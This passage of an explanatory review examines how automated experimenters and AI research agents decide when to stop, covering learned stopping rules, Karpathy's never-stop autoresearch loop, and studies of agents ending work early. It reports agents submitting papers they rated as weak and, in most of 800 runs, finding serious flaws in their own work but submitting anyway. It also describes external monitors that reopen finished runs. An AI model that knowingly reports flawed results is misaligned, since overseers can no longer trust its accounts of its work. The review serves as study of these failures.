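For someone who needs to make a decision, a free experiment also can't hurt on average, since they can ignore the result. But if no possible result would change the decision, the experiment is worth nothing to them, and they can stop without loss even if free experiments are still available. A system with Lindley's reward would carry on, because it is rewarded for a more precise answer whether or not anyone will use it.

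*How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* studies the decision-maker's version, in which a scientist minimises the expected loss from a wrong conclusion plus a cost for each observation. This version has no cap, so the backward calculation, which starts at the cap, can't be used. Instead, a 1963 theorem by Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins guarantees that a best procedure exists.

### How early stopping hides later experiments

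Most campaigns are too complicated for the exact calculation. With ten possible measurements and ten possible results for each, even four experiments have 100 million possible records. Weitzman's reservation values avoid this calculation, but they assume that opening one box gives no information about the others, and these experiments all concern the same unknown.

Cheng and Huan therefore use two neural networks. One is the design policy, which proposes the next experiment from the record so far. The other estimates the continuation value if that experiment is run next. The software decides whether to stop by comparing this estimate with the value of stopping, so the stopping policy doesn't need a third network.

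Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a possible true answer from the prior and simulate a campaign, with small random changes to the proposed experiments so that the system tries new ones.
2. End the campaign when the value of stopping is at least as large as the estimated value of continuing, or at the cap.
3. Adjust the second network so that its estimates match what the simulated campaigns returned.
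4. Adjust the first network towards experiments that the second one rates more highly.

Joint training can go wrong at the start. The untrained design policy proposes experiments that yield little information, so the second network learns that continuing is worth little, and the software stops its simulated campaigns early. Both learn only from experiments that took place, so the second network gets no evidence from later experiments to correct its low estimate, and the design policy gets no practice at them.

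The instrument from the earlier calibration example would produce this trap. Until a system has learned to calibrate it, no measurement is worth taking, so the system soon learns to stop immediately. It then never tries calibrating first, which would have made measuring worthwhile.

Cheng and Huan's theorem gives the best stopping policy for any design policy, including a bad one. For a system that never calibrates, the best policy is to stop immediately, so a correct stopping decision can keep a bad design policy from improving.

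Cheng and Huan describe the problem as circular because the stopping policy depends on the value of continuing, which depends on the stopping policy. An exact calculation avoids this circularity because each stage depends only on later stages, and the last stage is known. The difficulty arises when a system has to learn about the later stages from campaigns that it cut short based on its own early estimates.

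Their remedy is to overrule the stopping decision during training. When the software judges that a campaign should stop, it obeys with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−a(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

where ℓ is the number of training rounds so far, ℓ₀ is the round at which the probability reaches one half, and a sets how quickly it rises. The probability starts near zero, so almost every early campaign runs to the cap and both networks learn about the later experiments. It exceeds 0.999 in the last 30 rounds, when the system is learning under the stopping rule it will actually use. This is a form of curriculum learning, in which a system meets the harder parts of a task gradually.

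The curriculum made little difference on the measurement problem. With a cap of three measurements, systems trained with and without it learned to take all three when there was no penalty and one when each carried a penalty of 0.5. With a cap of four and a penalty of 0.25 per measurement, both came close to the best possible reward, though the system without the curriculum often stopped too early. Stopping early had little effect on reward here because stopping after one, two or three measurements gives rewards within 0.1 of each other.

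Cheng and Huan also tried a problem in which the results do affect what remains to be learned. Again, both systems ended with similar rewards. Of the five experiments allowed, they ran about one when the penalty per experiment was 0.5 and about two when it was 0.2.

### Searching for a source of pollution

The curriculum mattered more in a simulated search for a source of pollution. The source is at an unknown point in a square, and a current carries the pollutant across the square. The system has one mobile sensor and can take at most four readings. For each reading, it chooses how far and in which direction to move the sensor, so an early move determines which places the sensor can reach later as well as what it measures now.

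Cheng and Huan trained systems with and without the curriculum at three prices per reading:

| Price per reading | Without the curriculum | With the curriculum | Final rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ran to the cap | ran to the cap | comparable |
| 0.5 | stopped after about 2.4 readings on average | stopped after slightly more than 3 | higher with the curriculum |
| 0.8 | stopped earlier | stopped later | comparable |

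In the middle row, there are two locally best ways to run the search, and the longer one gives a clearly higher reward. Training without the curriculum settled on the shorter one. At 0.8 the two systems again settled on different lengths, but the benefit of the extra readings was about equal to the penalty for taking them, so the difference hardly affected the reward.

Cheng and Huan also show one search by each system with a penalty of 0.5 per reading. The system without the curriculum stopped after two readings and gained only 0.436 nats, for a total reward of −0.564 after penalties of 1.0. The system with the curriculum took three readings and gained 3.698 nats, for a total of 2.198 after penalties of 1.5. Besides the number of readings, the systems differed in the first moves they had learned. The averages over many searches are better evidence that the curriculum helped than this single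 pair.

When each reading carried a penalty of 0.5 or 0.8, both systems did better than any rule that stops after a fixed number of readings. This advantage was absent from the measurement problem. Here, a reading can show that the source is nearby or leave most of the square possible, so the value of another reading depends on what the sensor has found.

In another version, Cheng and Huan penalized each move by three times its length. The system then made short moves along a narrow path and took about 3.6 or 3.7 readings on average, with or without the curriculum. The penalty changed both where the system measured and how long it continued.

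The speed of the curriculum matters too. On the pollution problem, restoring the stopping rule quickly made training unstable and led to a worse policy, while slower schedules worked. On the measurement problem, every schedule tested led to the best policy. Someone with a new problem would not know beforehand whether a fast schedule would work, so restoring the stopping rule slowly is safer, though training takes longer.

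### Learned estimates and short campaigns

A more obvious design treats "stop" as one more action and lets the system learn when to take it. Cheng and Huan built such a system with a standard reinforcement-learning method and tested it on the measurement problem with no penalty for measuring, where the right answer is always to run to the cap. It did not reliably learn to do so, and it got less reward than the system that compares two values. This was one test on one easy problem, and Cheng and Huan had built the learned-stopping system themselves. Comparing two values is more practical in any case, because people can read both numbers at each decision and a separate program can make the comparison, even in a system whose designers do not want it to be an agent.

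The theorem assumes that the system uses the true value of continuing, whereas the trained system uses a network's estimate. Cheng and Huan give no bound on how much an error in that estimate could reduce the reward. They could check the estimates against an exact answer in the measurement problem but not in the pollution search.

All of Cheng and Huan's experiments are simulations, and the simulator that trained each system also generated its test results. The systems were therefore never tested under conditions that differed from their model, and it was under such conditions that the stopping rules for Bayesian optimisation lost most of their reliability. The problems also had few unknowns. In the pollution search, the system knew the strength and width of the source and had to find only its two coordinates. The software calculated posteriors on a grid of possible answers, which becomes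 impractical with more than a handful of unknowns, although Cheng and Huan suggest approximations for larger problems.

Cheng and Huan tested their method only on problems with a cap of five experiments or fewer. The hard cap is built into their networks, which have a separate set of inputs for the result of each earlier experiment and fill the unused ones with zeros. Foster and colleagues' network adds its results into a summary of constant size, so it can run for longer than the campaigns it was trained on. Cheng and Huan's system can choose any stopping point up to the cap, but to allow one more experiment, someone would have to build and train larger networks.

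## Autoresearch: fixed five-minute runs in a loop told never to stop

Cheng and Huan's system could choose when to stop, but it could run at most five experiments. Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, instead keeps running experiments until a person stops it. Each experiment trains a small language model for exactly five minutes.

Autoresearch is a research agent, meaning a language model connected to tools that proposes, runs and interprets experiments in a loop. Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, built it from three files:

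- `train.py`, about 630 lines long, contains the small model and its training procedure. The agent may change anything in it.
- `prepare.py` contains the data loading, the scoring and the time limit. The agent must not change it.
- `program.md` contains Karpathy's instructions to the agent, in ordinary English.

Verdent, a company that makes coding agents, describes the loop. The agent reads the training code, thinks of a change, makes it and trains the model for five minutes. It then scores the model on validation text, which is kept out of training. If the score improves, the agent saves the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

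The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the validation text, so lower is better. The agent also has some discretion over which changes to keep. Karpathy tells it that a tiny improvement isn't worth keeping if it makes the code ugly, and that deleting code without losing performance is always worth keeping.

Many research agents run inside a scaffold, which is program code that controls when the model runs and what happens to its output. Autoresearch has almost no scaffold; an existing coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, reads the instructions and carries out the loop itself.

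### Do the instructions say when to stop?

In the Fortune article *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) reports an analyst's view that the instruction file sets a time limit for each pass through the loop and a stopping criterion for when the agent should quit and write up its findings.

The five-minute limit ends a training run, but neither a very good score nor a long series of failures ends the campaign. In a passage of `program.md` quoted by Verdent, Karpathy writes "NEVER STOP" and tells the agent not to ask whether it should continue or whether it has reached a good stopping point. He explains that the person may be asleep and "expects you to continue working indefinitely until you are manually stopped".

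### Why limit the run but not the campaign?

A larger model may learn more from each training step but complete fewer steps in five minutes, so the agent has to weigh one against the other. According to the repository's progress chart, as reproduced by Garry's List, one of the first changes the agent kept halved the text processed in each step so that the model could take more steps. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* reports that in autoresearch@home, a community version, going from the best design's 12 layers to 16 increased the number of parameters by 84 per cent, cut the number of steps by 23 per cent and made the score worse.

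The larger model might well have won with an hour of training. The loop finds what works best in five minutes on a particular machine, and Verdent points out that scores from different machines aren't comparable.

The limit also means that a bad idea wastes at most five minutes, and it makes the pace predictable. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha calculates that the loop runs 12 experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

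The open-ended campaign serves a different purpose, which Karpathy described in a post quoted by VentureBeat as "the fastest research progress indefinitely and without any of your own involvement". If the agent stopped overnight to ask a question, the machine would sit idle until someone woke up. The instructions include no penalty for running more experiments, so no result is good enough to end the search, just as for Pandora when her boxes are free to open.

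The keep-or-revert rule makes this arrangement practical. It always saves the best version so far, so a person can stop the campaign at any time and lose at most five minutes of training. Successive rejects, by contrast, requires the total budget to be specified before the first round.

But an agent with no end date can't plan towards one, and under this rule every change must improve the score immediately. The agent can't accept a worse score now to make a later change more valuable. A laboratory makes that kind of trade-off when it uses an experiment for calibration.

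Because the agent can write any code, the campaign also can't run out of options the way the A-Lab's did when no recipes remained. Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the existing practice of automating the design of machine-learning models. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that older methods of searching for network designs were far weaker than a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments.

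### Reported results

Nearly all the results come from Karpathy himself. In one overnight session of 126 experiments, the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697, an improvement of 2.8 per cent. The chart in the repository shows 83 experiments, and the agent kept 15 of them.

In a longer session, the agent spent two days improving a 12-layer model. Kahn and VentureBeat report about 700 experiments and 20 improvements. BestHub reports 276 experiments and 29 improvements for what appears to be the same session, so the counts are uncertain.

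Karpathy then applied the improvements together to a larger model, and its "time to GPT-2" fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11 per cent. The *Leaderboard* of nanochat, the project autoresearch grew out of, defines this measure as the time a machine with eight H100 processors takes to train a model that outperforms OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 on a combination of 22 evaluations.

The larger model's faster training is the best evidence that the agent found real improvements, because lucky scores in five-minute runs would not have produced it. It doesn't show how many of the 20 changes helped. The larger model could still have trained faster if a few were useless or slightly harmful, so the speedup doesn't establish VentureBeat's claim that the changes "transferred perfectly".

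There is less evidence from other users. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, reported a 19 per cent gain on a company model after 37 overnight experiments. METR (2026), which measures AI agents' abilities, counts the nanochat speed-ups among anecdotes about what agents can contribute to AI research on their own.

### How luck gets kept

Training involves random choices that depend on a number called the seed, so the same code with a different seed gets a slightly different score. BestHub reports that one agent in autoresearch@home tested 100 seeds and found a spread of about 0.002 bits per byte, larger than many improvements other agents had claimed.

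Suppose none of the agent's changes has any effect. The true score is always 1.0000, and recorded scores vary around it by chance with a standard deviation of 0.002. The agent runs the original code once, then keeps any change that beats the best score so far.

The second run has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on, because luck is equally likely to favour any of them. After n changes, the expected number kept is therefore

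1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1)

| Useless changes tried | Average number kept | Average best recorded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.9968 | 1.0000 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 0.9950 | 1.0000 |
| 700 | 6.1 | 0.9937 | 1.0000 |

After 700 trials, the agent has kept about six changes and the model is no better than at the start. Half of the apparent gain came in the first ten trials, and later gains are smaller and rarer. A chart of these results would look the same as one from a project that was running out of easy improvements.

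The agent tests hundreds of different changes once each and keeps those with the luckiest results. This differs from repeated significance checks, in which a single hypothesis has many chances to look true.

Noise of this size would on average produce a gain of only about 0.005 over 126 trials. Karpathy's overnight gain was more than five times as large, so most of it must have been real, at least on the validation text. Several of the individual changes could still have been luck. One change kept in the repository's chart was a 5 per cent warmup, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, but Karpathy later noted that it had failed to reproduce.

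A large real improvement also makes the agent more likely to keep useless changes by luck. After many trials, the best score is usually a very lucky one, which a useless change will rarely beat. A large improvement replaces it with the score from a single new run, and the next useless change has an even chance of beating that. If nine useless changes follow a large improvement, the agent will keep about two of them on average. In practice the number should be lower, because many changes make the model clearly worse.

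### Seeds, minimum gains and fresh data

Running each change with four seeds and averaging the scores would halve the noise, so 700 useless changes would produce an apparent gain of 0.003 instead of 0.006. The agent would still keep about six of them, because the number of new best scores doesn't depend on the amount of noise.

Requiring a minimum gain reduces that number. If the agent kept a change only when it beat the best score by at least 0.004, it would keep about one of every 700 useless changes instead of six. It would also miss small real improvements. A change with a true benefit of 0.002 would pass only about one time in six, even if luck had not improved the score it had to beat.

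The two remedies work better together. With four seeds and a minimum gain of 0.002, the loop would still accept only about one useless change, and it would accept the real improvement of 0.002 half the time. Testing each change would take four times as much computing.

Neither remedy stops the agent from keeping changes that happen to suit the validation text used to score every run. A user on GitHub asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. VentureBeat quotes Karpathy calling the gains "real and substantial", but he was answering someone else, who had asked whether the gains were large enough to matter.

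To answer the first question, someone could train the original and final versions with new seeds and score both on text that the agent had never used. This works only if the agent doesn't use the results to choose more changes, which would turn the new text into another validation set.

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used an autoresearch loop to invent statistical models that predict well and that a language model can understand from a printed description. The agent worked with 65 datasets and 43 tests of that understanding, while the researchers held back another 16 datasets and 157 tests. One of the new models passed 71 per cent of the held-out tests, compared with 17 per cent for the most accurate existing model, and predicted nearly as well as that model on the original datasets. The held-out tests also guarded against the agent making its models print the answers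 to the tests it had been given.

Another check is to remove the kept changes one at a time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs in which agents tried to train a small model in fewer steps. A thorough round of removals and retuning improved the best result by about 20 steps out of 2,950, because some of the changes the agent had kept were making it worse.

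### Ten weeks under the same rule

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that spent about ten weeks redesigning an unusual kind of image classifier. It submitted about 150 training jobs, one at a time. Half of the substantial jobs took less than about two and a half hours, and the longest took six days. As in autoresearch, the agent kept a change if it beat the current best version and otherwise reverted it. The last line of the agent's written procedure is an instruction to return to the first line.

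People divided the campaign into phases and changed the task or the agent's tools between them.

| Phase | Images | Main changes at the start | Share of changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | none | 36% |
| 1b | CIFAR-10 | access to research papers, permission to edit code | 38% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 | larger model, more classes | 32% |
| 3 | ImageNet-1K | harder images, a request for bold ideas | 12% |

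The share of changes the agent kept fell steeply during the first phase, which the average doesn't show. The agent kept four of its first six changes, five of the next seven and only six of the last 29. Its first change raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, about four-fifths of the total gain on CIFAR-10.

Some of the later successes may have been luck. After its last large gain in the first phase, the agent tried 21 more changes and kept five, which together raised accuracy from 94.79 to 95.10 per cent. If none of the 21 had any real effect, it would still have kept about 2.7 by chance, on average. Run-to-run noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16 points could produce the whole gain. One of the five gained 0.01 points, or one image if the score came from CIFAR-10's standard set of 10,000 test images. The agent later discarded another change with the same 0.01-point gain, so it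 was inconsistent about which changes it kept. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that they did not repeat every accepted change with several seeds.

The agent also drifted towards small changes. After a bold idea failed, it proposed only cautious ones for several turns. In the last phase, it found a change that brought accuracy to 77.91 per cent, from 77.65 at the start of the phase, and then tried five narrow variations on it, all of which failed. In its notes from this period, it planned to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but it next proposed another variation.

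Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the keep-or-revert rule, which rewards only immediate gains and makes the agent build on a single version. They argue this partly because the share of proposals that changed code, not just settings, rose from 5 to 76 per cent in phase 1b with the same model. But the keep-or-revert rule didn't change either, so the increase shows that tools and instructions matter, and several of those changed at once. Safdar and Saadeldin call their explanation a hypothesis from a single run. A proper test would compare the same agent under different rules.

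The agent had no rule for recognising when a line of search was exhausted. A simple rule of stopping after ten tests without an improvement would have ended the first phase after 40 changes. People changed the agent's tools after 42 changes, so the rule would have saved little, but they could have used it to decide when to step in. They eventually ended the campaign because progress had stalled and they wanted to finish their analysis.

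### Where the persistence comes from

Singh and colleagues also told their agent to keep going until someone stopped it. If it stopped on its own, it received an automatic message to continue. The user decided when the agent had done enough, typically after 50 to 200 iterations.

A few lines of code can send such a message. With that code in place, an agent that would have stopped after 20 iterations and one that would never have stopped produce campaigns of the same length, so you can't tell from the length how persistent an agent would be if left alone.

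Autoresearch has no such message, so its persistence depends more on the model. According to Verdent, Karpathy's documentation warned that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, didn't seem to work because it ignored the instruction never to stop. Prime Intellect later found that two agents given the same rules differed greatly in how readily they stopped. A long autoresearch campaign is therefore some evidence that the model can follow an instruction for many hours, but much weaker evidence that it would pursue the goal without the instruction.

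An agent told never to stop can still choose its experiments skilfully, just as people told to work long hours are still agents. But an employee can usually decide that a project is no longer worthwhile and say so. An agent that obeys "never stop" doesn't consider whether the next experiment is worth running. In Safdar and Saadeldin's campaign, the agent's notes about being stuck had no effect on how long it ran. Even Wald's test has more control over the length of its campaign, because its results determine when it stops.

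To test whether an agent can judge when to stop, researchers would have to remove the instruction never to stop and the automatic message, and add a penalty for each experiment. They could then see whether the agent stops sooner when the penalty rises or the improvements dwindle.

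## Research agents that decide for themselves when they are finished

Many research agents have a deadline and a budget but may hand in their work before either runs out. Their instructions describe a product, such as a publishable paper, and the agents judge whether they have finished it. In several recent studies, agents handed in work that they had judged inadequate in their own reviews, sometimes with most of their money unspent.

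### Six days and $3,000 for an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main research questions from two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, which was unpublished, so it couldn't look up the answer. One of the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the result as a conference submission.

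One question was whether changing a language model's weights can control its "personas", or stable patterns of behaviour. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data like TabPFN becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old.

Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from several companies. It had $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for renting processors, and an initial time limit of five days. It could check its remaining time and money at any time, and Kirgis and colleagues encouraged it to use the whole budget. It could also request reviews of its drafts from three outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form.

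By the end of the fifth day, both agents had submitted a draft and declared the work complete. In their completion reports, they rated their papers "weak reject" and listed what they would do with more time. The researchers gave them another 24 hours. The personas agent spent nine of those hours testing a new method, which failed, and then finished. The detector agent submitted its final version two hours before the new deadline, and its last self-review was again a "weak reject".

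The human reviewers were harsher, giving the personas paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre".

The personas agent had used just over a third of its $3,000 and the detector agent about 41 per cent.

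Two runs are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, acknowledge that their known position in the debate about self-improving AI could have influenced how they did the research. A reader noted in a comment below the summary that the study tested a model and a scaffold together, so a better scaffold might improve the results without any change to the model. But none of this affects the spending figures, and the agents' own reviews had raised many of the human reviewers' objections.

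### The decision that came too early

The detector agent left money unspent but used about 142 of its 144 hours, so it hardly stopped early. Its decision near the start to stop looking for new approaches did more harm.

In pilot runs, agents committed to an approach too quickly. Kirgis and colleagues therefore told the agents not to begin writing until they had explored for 48 hours, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The rule had little effect. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but it got some positive results from a quick test of the first, ignored the other two, and finished exploring after five hours. Within 14 hours, the detector agent had rejected all six approaches it considered, and it spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that the detector could not exist.

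The agent ran a small campaign on each of those six approaches and ended each one on weak evidence. Suppose that one approach works, and that a quick test of a working approach succeeds half the time. An agent that tests each approach once has an even chance of discarding the good one. If it ran four independent tests of each and kept any approach that passed at least one, that chance would fall to 1 in 16. It would also keep more useless approaches, but later tests could weed them out. At the detector agent's pace, four times as much testing would have taken about 56 hours, less than half of the original five days. But the extra tests would have needed better data, because the agent's early experiments used artificial changes to the data, and repeating them would have repeated their faults.

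The agents also started with their most ambitious ideas. Since they rejected ideas too easily, they tended to end up with the weakest ones.

After that, the agents revised their work. The detector agent received a "weak reject" in each of ten rounds of review. It narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of starting again. A subagent with no memory of the failed work could have made a fresh start, but the agents rarely used subagents this way.

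The reviewers had to say what would change their scores. Africa wrote that good answers to his questions, for example from the experiments he suggested, would raise his. Nguyen wrote that his score could move if the paper made clear which detection method it used and presented the result as a baseline, which called for more rewriting than research. He also asked for more tests on real data, but said that these would not move his score unless the paper included a new detection method. If the detector agent was never going to look for one, more experiments for the same paper were worth very little and it was reasonable to end the research, but giving up on new methods after 14 hours was a mistake.

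Kirgis and colleagues also expect that more time would have led to a longer paper with the same central faults. An unspent budget is therefore weak evidence that an agent stopped too early, because the agent may have run out of good ideas.

### Premature termination in 800 runs

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, looked for failures in a much larger sample. They ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. Each run ended when the agent submitted a final report or used up its budget. Another AI agent then read the code, data, logs and report from every run and checked for 45 kinds of failure.

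One of the 45 is premature termination, which Fei and colleagues define as "giving up or raising exceptions at the first sign of execution friction". That definition is narrower than finishing with money left. Neither agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up that easily. For example, when four rented machines kept crashing, the detector agent found that a system directory was missing and fixed the problem.

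Premature termination was not among the main failures. Fei and colleagues report one combined figure for it and two other failures, endless small adjustments and persistence with a dead end. The three account for about 3 per cent of the 12,712 failures found, or roughly 390. They count each kind of failure at most once per run, so premature termination affected at most about half of the 800 runs, and probably far fewer. The other two failures involve continuing too long with the wrong thing, so the combined figure doesn't show whether agents more often stop too soon or too late.

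The most common failure relates to how agents decide they are finished. In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5 per cent), the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work but submitted the report without fixing it.

In one run, the agent compared simple models with a neural network for predicting the energy needed to heat and cool buildings. It reported that a simple model's error was 22.4 per cent lower than the network's. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in the data, while the agent noted that more than 60 per cent was typical. The agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its review section, yet left it at the start of the abstract. Another experiment was clearly worth running. The agent could have retrained the network or added a simple baseline for comparison, which Fei and colleagues say would have taken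 one line of code.

On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, the judging agent's agreement with the experts was 0.75, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Fei and colleagues are less confident in its labels for the family of failures that includes premature termination and unfixed flaws, because these take more judgement to identify than, say, a mismatch between code and report. They also can't rule out that tight limits on time and computing caused some of the early endings.

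Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures, at 1,396, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had the most, at 1,818, but the most frequent kinds of failure were largely the same across all eight systems. Fei and colleagues conclude that the underlying weakness lies in the models and not in any one scaffold. Their design can't establish this, because six of the eight models ran on the same scaffold, Claude Code, and no model ran on more than one.

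### A monitor that reopens finished runs

If an agent finds a flaw and finishes anyway, software outside the agent can send it back to work. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, built such a monitor and tested it on an agent trying to improve a vegetation model's fire component, which predicts how much land burns in each region of the world.

The monitor starts the agent and controls its terminal. When the agent appears to have finished, it does the following:

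1. It waits until the agent's processes have ended and the result files have stopped changing.
2. It sends a summary of the evidence to a judge, which is a language model working separately from the agent.
3. The judge reports whether the work meets the task's conditions.
4. The monitor records the run as finished or sends the agent a message to continue.

An agent can write a final report, but only the monitor can end the run. The agent and the judge both used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the judge had no advantage in general ability, but it had a separate context, a fixed checklist and no candidate of its own.

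Without the monitor, the agent tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. Srinivasan and Paragiri also added a paragraph to the prompt encouraging the agent to borrow ideas from other fields. The agent began combining mechanisms earlier, but it still stopped after one pass and its best results were no better.

Srinivasan and Paragiri describe two runs that the monitor kept going. In one, it made the agent try combinations of mechanisms that the agent had skipped, but none replaced the original model. In the other, the agent tried to stop with a candidate whose score was within noise of the original's, and the monitor required more work. They do not report that the extra work led to a better candidate.

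The additional pass in the first run ruled out combinations that the agent would otherwise have left untested, which gave better reason to keep the original model. But a single run can't show whether that justified the extra work. One of the strongest candidates in the study came from a run with no monitor.

The judge also influenced which result the agent kept. In one run, two candidates had nearly identical global scores, 0.6774 and 0.6767, but the first lowered the score for boreal forests by 0.086 and the second by only 0.004. The agent kept the second, whereas a rule that ended the campaign at the best global score would have wrongly kept the first.

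Most of this evidence comes from individual runs that Srinivasan and Paragiri chose to describe, so it does not show how often the monitor changes an outcome. In some runs, the message to continue arrived while the agent was shutting down, so the monitor never certified the research even though it was complete.

### Minimum efforts, plateaus and caps

A monitor with a judge still depends on a language model's judgement. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) instead uses ordinary code to decide whether the agent may stop. The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, tuned the training of small neural networks that steer a spacecraft towards a target. At each turn, it had to either propose an experiment, with a written hypothesis and a prediction of what would count as failure, or ask to stop.

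The software accepts a request to stop only if the campaign has met its target, or if the agent has both completed at least six experiments and varied at least four aspects of training, such as the data, the optimizer or the network's architecture. If the agent claims success without having met the target, the software rejects the request.

The campaign also ends without a request if any of these things happens:

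- it reaches its target
- it reaches a limit on time, experiments, turns or money
- the agent makes three failed or invalid proposals in a row
- the last six successful experiments bring no improvement larger than the noise

Reaching the target ends the campaign automatically, so the agent's own request to stop matters mainly when it gives up before then. The minimum of six experiments makes it harder to give up after a bad start. The requirement to vary four aspects is weaker than it looks, because the agent labels its own proposals and can give one proposal several labels. A single experiment that changes all four aspects could therefore satisfy it.

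A less obvious weakness of the plateau rule is that it can stop a campaign that is still improving, because gains no larger than the measured noise don't count. When it can, the software measures this noise by training the starting configuration with different random seeds. In the second of two tasks, the spacecraft had to dock while keeping out of a forbidden zone. Lower scores were better, zero was perfect, the target was 0.7 and the measured noise was 1.55. Once the best score fell below 1.55, no later experiment could improve on it by more than the noise, so six more successful experiments would end the campaign even if the score was still falling towards the target.

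The first task, a simple rendezvous, had a similar problem. The noise was 0.26 metres for the starting configuration but only 0.007 metres for the best one, so near the end an improvement could be more than 30 times the current noise and still count as no progress. Without a noise measurement, the software uses 5 per cent of the best score so far. That would have worked better here because it shrinks as the results improve.

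Jain and Linares ran one campaign on each task. The rendezvous campaign lasted 57 experiments and reduced the average final error from about 16 metres to 0.094 metres. The docking campaign lasted 23 experiments and reached a score of 0.33. The gains persisted when Jain and Linares retrained the best configurations with ten new seeds each. They do not say which condition ended either campaign, or whether the agent ever asked to stop and was unable to. Both campaigns ran far past the six-experiment minimum, so the results don't show whether it made a difference.

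Deep Research, the system described in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), leaves more of the stopping decision to the model. It works mainly on biology and repeats a cycle of planning, searching the literature, analysing data and revising a hypothesis. In its autonomous mode, a run ends when the planner proposes no next steps, or after 20 cycles by default. In a second mode, another agent decides after each cycle whether to continue or ask a person for guidance, with a default limit of five cycles.

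Stopping on an empty plan resembles the A-Lab's rule of stopping when no recipes remain, but anyone could list the A-Lab's recipes and check that none remained. A language model can almost always propose another literature search, so an empty plan could mean either that it has answered the question or that it has failed to propose anything more. The system treats both as success. Each discovery also tends to lengthen the plan, because the planner adds a search for earlier reports of the same finding. The cap of 20 cycles may therefore end more runs than an empty plan does.

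In the five-cycle mode, the agent's reasons for pausing include "diminishing returns" and "low marginal value". These come close to weighing the value of continuing against the resources it would require, but the agent doesn't quantify either. Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only the system's data-analysis component, so there is no evidence about how well either mode chooses when to stop.

These rules also differ in who can waive them. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a subagent could waive the 48-hour minimum, and exploration ended early despite it. Jain and Linares's agent could not waive the six-experiment minimum, because the software counted the experiments. Such a minimum can force an agent to run more experiments but cannot improve its ideas. Fei and colleagues similarly argue that, in self-review, software can hold back a report until the agent fixes a flaw it has written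 down but can't flag a hypothesis the agent never considered.

### Why do the agents finish early?

In the logs, both of Kirgis and colleagues' agents often check how much time and money they have left, so lack of information about the budget is not the reason.

Kirgis and colleagues think, though they did not test it, that the agents underestimate what they can do in the time available. Language models learn from text written by people, who cannot rework a paper in a few hours. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in those hours but may not take this into account. This would explain why one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. It explains the unspent money less well, because an agent that judged its time too short could have paid for more subagents to work in parallel.

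They repeated the detector task with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running on Codex. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, about seven times as fast as Opus 4.8 had on the same question. The agent spent most of the money trying out hypotheses before it began testing a promising one on a larger scale, and it had a few hundred dollars left for writing. The draft had many of the same faults as before.

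The two runs aren't directly comparable, although the second looks like the opposite mistake to the first. In the second run, a loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left, so it could not finish with money unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol paced its spending badly in that run, but the result doesn't show whether it would have stopped early without the loop.

Forgetting may also have contributed. Over several days an agent has to summarise its earlier work to make room for more, and instructions can get lost. An agent could have kept track of its remaining money but forgotten that it was supposed to spend it. Both agents exceeded the page limit, and one never used the paid review that Kirgis and colleagues had given it. A software fault added to the problem by forcing 14 restarts in the detector run and five in the personas run.

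Another possibility is that training gives models a habit of wrapping up. Kirgis and colleagues cite a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models. According to the note, someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. Codex also ignored Karpathy's instruction never to stop, while other agents followed it. These differences between models are consistent with an effect of training, but the scaffolds and tasks differed too. A model might acquire the habit much as Cheng and Huan's system did, by stopping its practice campaigns too early to learn what later experiments were worth. However, none of these studies examined how the models were trained.

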